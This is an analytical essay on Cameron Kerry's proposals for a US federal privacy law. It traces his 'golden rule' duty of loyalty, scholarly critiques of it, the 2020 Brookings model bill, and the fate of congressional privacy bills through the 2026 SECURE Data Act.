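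The sale does, however, violate the 2012 principle of respect for context, because she shared the readings to follow her training and had no reason to expect an insurer to see them. But under the 2015 draft, the app could try the sale again with a clear message on her screen and an easy way to refuse. If its analysis of the data then led to higher premiums for several people, the company responsible would also have to check whether the effects differed by race, age, sex and other traits.

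The golden rule forbids the original sale because the app profits at the runner's expense. It is less clear whether the message would change that. Trust law lets a beneficiary approve a conflict of interest if she understands it, but Kerry's main complaint is that people rarely understand what they approve.

The golden rule can also permit more than respect for context does. Suppose the app notices an irregular heartbeat and warns the runner, who never expected it to look for one. Her surprise might count against the app under respect for context, but the warning is plainly in her interest. Kerry had seen this problem in 2014, when he urged the Commerce Department to weigh benefits as well as risks when judging context. He cited medical researchers who said that most patients are happy for their records to help find a cure, even one that comes too late for them.

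### Why not copy Europe?

Kerry led the US government's talks with the EU on privacy while Europe was drafting the GDPR, and he found "a lot of good in it". The law applies one set of rules to all personal data, and complying with it had forced companies to find out what data they held and why.

Kerry rejected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model for America because it spells out in detail how companies must manage privacy and keep records. He thought its "right to be forgotten" would be hard to reconcile with the First Amendment. He also warned that strict limits on why companies use data and how long they keep it may prevent useful, unplanned discoveries by AI. Requiring a human explanation of important algorithmic decisions could help prevent discrimination, he wrote, but may also slow AI development.

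Kerry's own blueprint was less different than he implies. The 2015 draft required companies to delete or de-identify data within a reasonable time after it had served its original purpose, with some exceptions. A purpose limit that hinders an AI developer is the same kind of rule that Weitzner wanted to use against Cambridge Analytica. The 2012 principles were looser mainly because Kerry and his colleagues replaced strict data minimization with "reasonable limits", partly to let companies search for unforeseen correlations.

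Later events give Kerry's prediction some support. In June 2024 Meta postponed training its AI models on European users' public posts, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It went ahead in May 2025, so European law delayed it by about a year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI with personal data. The Commission evidently thought the law was unclear for AI developers, and perhaps too restrictive. But it proposed to fix this with a flexible provision that was already in the GDPR, and that Kerry had compared to his golden rule. These events don't show how much AI development Europe lost because of the GDPR, if any.

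Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts the premise. In *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), she writes that American policymakers have largely accepted technology companies' story that innovation requires broad freedom to reuse data. Her complaint about the GDPR is nearly the opposite of Kerry's. She finds it too vague about what companies must build, so compliance can become box-checking.

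### Serving users and shareholders

The best-known critique of information fiduciaries is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They were responding to Balkin, not Kerry, and used Facebook as their main example. But Kerry's golden rule includes a similar requirement, so most of their objections apply to it too.

In *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a summary of their article, Khan and Pozen point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and Khan and Pozen don't see how the law could favor users without dismantling the advertising business, a step Balkin had ruled out. They say a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with their friends. They also fear that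 the fiduciary idea would distract lawmakers from Facebook's market dominance, and doubt that it would help much with the First Amendment.

Balkin restated his theory in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), where he bases the duties on people's dependence on digital companies and their vulnerability to them. This partly answers the objection drawn from the comparison with doctors, because people can be vulnerable to a company that has no professional expertise.

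Andrew Tuch, a scholar of corporate law, answers the objection about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. He argues that directors must run a company within the law, so if the law requires loyalty to users, directors do not wrong shareholders by complying. This seems right, and it would protect Kerry's rule as well. A company doesn't wrong its investors by obeying pollution law at some cost to its profits. But Tuch's answer removes only the legal conflict. Facebook would still earn its money from advertisers, so it would have a strong incentive to interpret loyalty as narrowly as a court allowed.

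Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who had drawn on fiduciary law before Balkin did, wrote on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He had meant to adapt some concepts from fiduciary law, much as Kerry did. Adapting only some concepts makes the proposal easier to defend but leaves open what it would require. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who favor a duty of loyalty, acknowledge this problem in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), where they ask whether loyalty means obeying people or deciding what is best for them. Kerry's rule raises the same question whenever users want something that is bad for them.

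### Can loyalty work for millions of users?

Cohen objects on more practical grounds that a duty of loyalty suits a relationship between two people who know each other, while an online service deals with millions of users through a standard interface. She trusts her office chair not to collapse, but if it did, a lawyer would want to discuss its materials and manufacturing specifications, and would gain little from discussing her relationship with the manufacturer. Likewise, regulators don't keep banks safe by telling them to be loyal to depositors. She would prefer concrete design requirements, along with audits and stress tests like those for banks.

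She also thinks the FTC is too weak to enforce broad duties. It has little money and less rulemaking power than other independent agencies. Its settlements leave most of the supervision to private auditors and the companies' own compliance staff. When it punishes one company, others can carry on as before. She writes that even Facebook's $5 billion penalty came to about a month's earnings, which is true of its revenue but not its profit. A month after her essay appeared, the Supreme Court weakened the agency further by ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use a provision it had long relied on to recover money from companies.

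In a footnote, Cohen cites a 2020 Brookings report that Kerry co-wrote as perhaps the clearest expression of the "conventional wisdom" that enforcement means lawsuits by individuals or agencies. Her alternatives include taking away the profits from illegal uses of data and making executives personally liable. The 2018 essay offers little answer to this criticism, since Kerry relies on the FTC throughout and says almost nothing about its budget or powers. Her point about loyalty is less damaging to him, because a general duty can coexist with specific design rules and could cover practices that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

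### Too vague to follow?

Companies complain that they cannot follow a standard if they learn what it means only when the FTC sues someone. Kerry answered in 2014 that courts had applied uncertain ideas such as "reasonable care" for centuries, and he thought the FTC was already building up a common law of privacy. In 2024, a reviewer on the law blog Balkinization offered a similar defense when discussing work by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who expects repeated application to "flesh out" a standard. The reviewer adds that American agencies may generally choose between writing rules and deciding cases.

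Comparing the FTC's record to common law makes it look better than it is. Judges explain their decisions, and later courts follow or reject their reasoning. Because the FTC settles most of its privacy cases, courts seldom say what the law requires, and in *LabMD* the court ruled against the agency. A statute containing Kerry's principles would give the agency a firmer legal basis, but companies might still wait years for enough decisions to guide them.

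Codes of conduct could have given companies answers sooner, but they were the part of the plan that had done poorly in trials. Weitzner also thought it was reasonable for advocates to worry that industry would use the codes to weaken the law. In 2018 Kerry conceded that a baseline law might need "more robust mandates for standards" than the 2012 plan had, though he still wanted those standards to be voluntary and developed by consensus.

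## How was the essay received, and what became of its ideas in Congress?

Kerry presented his ideas for legislation on a Brookings podcast, *America's data privacy problem*. Because Brookings was interviewing its own fellow, this was closer to publicity than to evidence of how the essay was received. The critics whose arguments bear most on the essay, such as Khan and Pozen, were mostly responding to something else. The clearest follow-up to the essay is a 2020 report that Kerry co-wrote, which turned his general ideas into a model bill.

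Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) hoped *Bridging the Gaps* would break a deadlock in the Senate. In November 2019 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had introduced a privacy bill, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, had released a draft of his own. The two proposals had a lot in common. Both required consent to use sensitive data, and both let people opt out of having their other data passed to third parties. But Cantwell's bill let individuals sue with almost no restrictions and let states keep stricter laws. Wicker's draft allowed no private suits and overrode every state privacy law except those on data breaches.

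Kerry's co-authors were John Morris, who had worked with him on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and the Brookings researchers Caitlin Chin and Nicol Turner Lee. The four drew on conversations with about 175 people from academia, civil society, government and industry, whom they do not name because many spoke off the record. They disclose that Apple, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Verizon give money to Brookings, and say that no donation influenced their conclusions. All seven companies have a stake in a federal privacy law because it would bind them, but the model bill would have let individuals sue them, which most of the industry opposed.

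Kerry and colleagues cite the 2018 essay for its criticism of consent and for the aim of shifting the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to companies. They also quote its remark that even the plainest privacy notice is too much to read.

### A softer golden rule

The 2020 model has two milder duties in place of the golden rule.

Under the duty of loyalty, a company would have to adopt reasonable policies for handling data "in a manner that respects the privacy of individuals". What is reasonable would depend on the size of the company and the nature of the data, so a corner pharmacy would have to do less than Google. Companies could use data only to the extent necessary and proportionate, and only for purposes "reasonably foreseeable within the context" of their relationship with the person. They would also have to explain their practices fairly.

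The duty of care forbids companies from handling data in ways that foreseeably cause certain harms, including financial, physical and reputational injury, illegal discrimination, and unexpected intrusions that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Kerry and colleagues tie this duty to negligence law and explicitly distinguish it from fiduciary duties, which demand much more. A driver, for example, owes pedestrians reasonable care but doesn't have to put their interests first.

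Respect for context remains in the phrase about foreseeable purposes, which Kerry and colleagues adapted from Wicker's draft. They wanted an objective test that companies could not rewrite in their privacy policies. But a practice can become foreseeable because enough companies adopt it. Most people who install a free app can foresee that it will sell their data, but that gives a court little basis for deciding whether the sale is appropriate.

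In the earlier example, a runner's fitness app sells her heart-rate readings to a life insurer. Under the 2020 model, the readings would probably count as sensitive, so the app would need her express consent. The golden rule casts doubt on the sale even if she agrees, but the sale would be much easier to defend under the duty of loyalty. She might have a stronger case under the duty of care, where she could argue that a higher premium is a foreseeable financial injury. Kerry's 2020 model is less ambitious than the golden rule, but it lists harms that courts already know how to recognize.

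### Why keep consent at all?

Kerry and colleagues write that they would ideally have avoided consent altogether. They kept it because nearly every other proposal did, because people say they want control over their data, and because the alternative was to ban some uses of sensitive data outright, and they thought such a ban would be hard to define.

The 2020 model was meant to make requests for consent rarer. Cantwell's definition of sensitive data covered all email addresses, phone numbers and "online activities", so companies would have had to ask permission for almost everything. The model defines sensitive data more narrowly and exempts brief uses of it, such as when someone asks a phone for the nearest coffee shop and the company discards the location right after answering.

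The model splits the privacy policy into three documents. People would see a short notice when they had a choice to make, and could read a basic statement for more detail. A comprehensive, machine-readable disclosure would serve regulators, journalists and researchers. This applies Kerry and Susser's shared view that notices help experts more than ordinary readers.

### Who gives way on state laws and lawsuits?

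The 2018 essay dealt briefly with federal preemption of state privacy laws and left enforcement to the FTC. By 2020, disagreements over preemption and individuals' right to sue were holding up the rest of the privacy legislation in Congress, and Kerry and his colleagues called these two questions the "endgame issues".

They sided mostly with business on preemption. Federal law would override "inconsistent" state laws on collecting, processing, sharing and securing data, even where the state law protected people better. States would keep many other laws, including those on civil rights, breach notification, and student and library records. The FTC could decide whether federal law overrode a particular state law. After eight years, states could again pass stricter privacy laws if they explicitly stated that those laws supplemented the federal one.

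Kerry and colleagues copied this sunset from the 1996 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That precedent is discouraging, because the credit industry lobbied against the earlier sunset and Congress abolished it in 2003, before it took effect. Kerry and colleagues expected companies to lobby again and thought the resulting debate in Congress would be valuable, but it would probably favor the side with more lobbyists.

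They conceded more to privacy advocates on private suits. Stacey Gray and Polly Sanderson of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, set out the dispute in *Endgame Issues*. Advocates fear that a federal agency will lack the money or the will to enforce the law, especially when a violation harms only a few people. Business groups reply that privacy harms are hard to measure and that class-action lawyers have a financial incentive to bring weak cases. *Bridging the Gaps* illustrates the companies' concern with a law against robocalls that allows up to $500 per violation. In 2019, a class action under that law produced an award of $925 million against the marketing company ViSalus.

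The compromise was to let people sue, but to make them prove more for some violations than for others:

- For breaches of the duty of care, they would not have to show that the company knew it was breaking the law.
- For breaches of the duty of loyalty and of the rules on consent, security and civil rights, they would have to show "knowing or reckless" disregard for privacy.
- For administrative failings, such as not appointing a privacy officer, the violation would have to be "willful or repeated".

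Most successful plaintiffs would recover only their actual losses and legal costs, but a court could award up to $1,000 a day for willful or repeated violations. Before suing, people would usually have to complain to the company and give it a chance to respond. Class actions would face extra restrictions borrowed from securities law.

This would have stopped many trivial lawsuits. It would also have made the duty of loyalty, the model's closest thing to the golden rule, hard for individuals to enforce, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company's managers knew. The model therefore still depends heavily on the FTC, and Kerry and colleagues wanted it to hire at least 500 more people to work on privacy. The British regulator already had more than 500 employees for a country with a fifth of the US population.

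Gray and Sanderson called the report "a highly practical starting point", but their praise was not independent, because their organization had given technical help with it.

### 53 to 2

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to becoming law. Kerry's *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026) describes a "grand bargain" in which Congress would override many state privacy laws in exchange for strong federal protections and some right to sue, and says the 2022 bill reflected this kind of bargain. That is a fair description, but it does not show that the drafters got the idea from Brookings, because the trade is an obvious one when one party insists on overriding state laws and the other on a right to sue.

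The bill restricted companies' handling of data more than the 2020 model did. Companies could collect, use and share only the data they needed to provide a product or service, or for a list of permitted purposes such as security. They could not expand this list by rewriting their privacy policies. The bill also banned discriminatory uses of data and allowed limited private lawsuits.

Wicker negotiated the bill with the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Cantwell, who chaired the corresponding Senate committee, did not join them. On July 20, 2022, the House committee approved the bill 53 to 2. A coalition of 48 groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a full House vote, but she declined because California's leaders objected to losing parts of their state law. Kerry says he spoke with influential California representatives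 who would have defied her if the bill had reached the floor.

In July 2023 Kerry published *How privacy legislation can help address AI* in the Brookings series *The Privacy Debate*. The 2020 model had already dealt with AI by requiring large companies to assess important algorithms before using them and to audit the results.

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. A House subcommittee approved it on May 23, and the full committee planned to consider it on June 27. Some Republicans objected to the civil rights provision, so McMorris Rodgers removed it. Many advocacy groups and Democrats then withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed allowing private lawsuits, and House Republican leaders were rumored to be unwilling to take up the bill. It failed before the full committee voted.

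Kerry's two endgame issues contributed to both failures, as he had expected. In 2024, however, a dispute over civil rights, which he had classed as only "hard", broke up the coalition first.

### The SECURE Data Act

In February 2025 House Republicans formed a working group to write a new bill without Democrats. Representative John Joyce introduced the bill on April 21, 2026, as H.R. 8413, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act.

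The bill would give people the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that leads to important decisions about them. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, but could otherwise collect whatever was "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they had disclosed. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, but would first have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation.

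The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In *SECURE Data Act*, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expect this to displace state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some sectoral laws.

| | 2018 essay | 2020 model | 2022 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Not enough on its own | Required for narrowly defined sensitive data | Secondary to the limits on data | Required for sensitive data; opt-out for some other uses |
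| Data limits | Uses that fit the context and people's interests | Uses reasonably foreseeable in context | What a product or service needs, plus permitted purposes | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Preemption | Possible trade for a strong federal law | Inconsistent state laws; states may go further after eight years | State privacy laws, with exceptions | Any state law that "relates to" the bill |
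| Private suits | No specific proposal | Allowed, with tiered limits | Allowed, with limits | None |

Kerry reviewed the bill's text the day after its release and called it a composite of state laws, "maybe not the lowest common denominator but close to it". His main complaint, which he had also made in 2018, was that the bill leaves notice and choice in place. If a company may collect anything relevant to a purpose it has disclosed, he argued, it can write a broad disclosure and continue as before. He described pop-ups and check boxes as "thin protection".

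He was warmer about the bill's provision letting independent organizations write codes of conduct that companies could follow to show they were obeying the law. The idea goes back to the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and the 2022 and 2024 bills also included such codes. Although the codes had done poorly in trials, this part of Kerry's original plan has outlasted the golden rule.

Kerry thought a comprehensive law had little chance without another grand bargain, and that the bill's broad preemption of state law made such a bargain harder to reach. In 2022 the resistance to preemption had come from California, but now many more states had laws to defend.

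### What happened at the hearing?

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, 2026. Its supporters mostly talked about uniformity. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican chair, said whether the law protects Americans' data "depends entirely on which state they're in", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Twenty-two states had privacy laws by then. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences between them, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce also backed the bill, praising its uniform standard and predictable enforcement in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

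Pallone, now the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Maryland could no longer stop companies from selling its residents' sensitive data. Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from every data broker in one step. Outside the hearing, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection also opposed the bill because it would stop the state from passing stronger protections as new risks appeared.

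Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made the fullest case against the bill in her *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*. She said that every soccer league her eight-year-old joins makes her download an app to see the schedule, and that she must either accept the app's terms or do without it. She cited Connecticut's attorney general, who called a similar rule in his state's law an "exploitable standard" because companies can justify unnecessary collection by disclosing it. She also noted that the bill does not ban manipulative designs, such as a bright "accept" button beside a barely visible option to refuse.

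Fitzgerald's point about browser signals is especially damaging to the SECURE Data Act. The bill would not require companies to honor opt-out signals such as Global Privacy Control, although twelve states do. It would give the secretary of commerce three years to report on whether such signals are feasible. She says state laws already guarantee them to 80 million Americans.

Fitzgerald concluded that the bill would be worse than no federal law at all. This seems right for people in Maryland or California. It is less clear for people in the 28 states without a comprehensive law, who would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. Whether the bill would leave them worse off depends on what their own legislatures would otherwise have done.

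She also argued that federal privacy laws usually let states go further, citing the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That act does override state law on some subjects, which is why its sunset mattered. But her broader point stands, because her organization had supported the 2022 and 2024 bills despite their preemption clauses. It would accept the trade Kerry recommended when the federal protections were strong enough.

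Two Republicans had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack wanted companies to get a clear opt-in before sharing people's data. Cliff Bentz asked what real consent looks like online and admitted that he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes". Kerry's view of the problem had evidently spread to both parties, though his proposed solution had not.

### Where the bill stands

At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its introduction and referral to two committees. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law before the end of the year "vanishingly small", as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*. States continued to pass comprehensive laws. Those in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont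 takes effect in 2028.

Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in November, according to Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. In April, Kerry had speculated that such a result might lead to a deal before the new Congress met. Republicans might settle for what they could still get, and Democrats might compromise because the president would keep his veto for two more years. He added that similar incentives had not worked before. H.R. 8413 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and any successor will start in committees that Democrats control.
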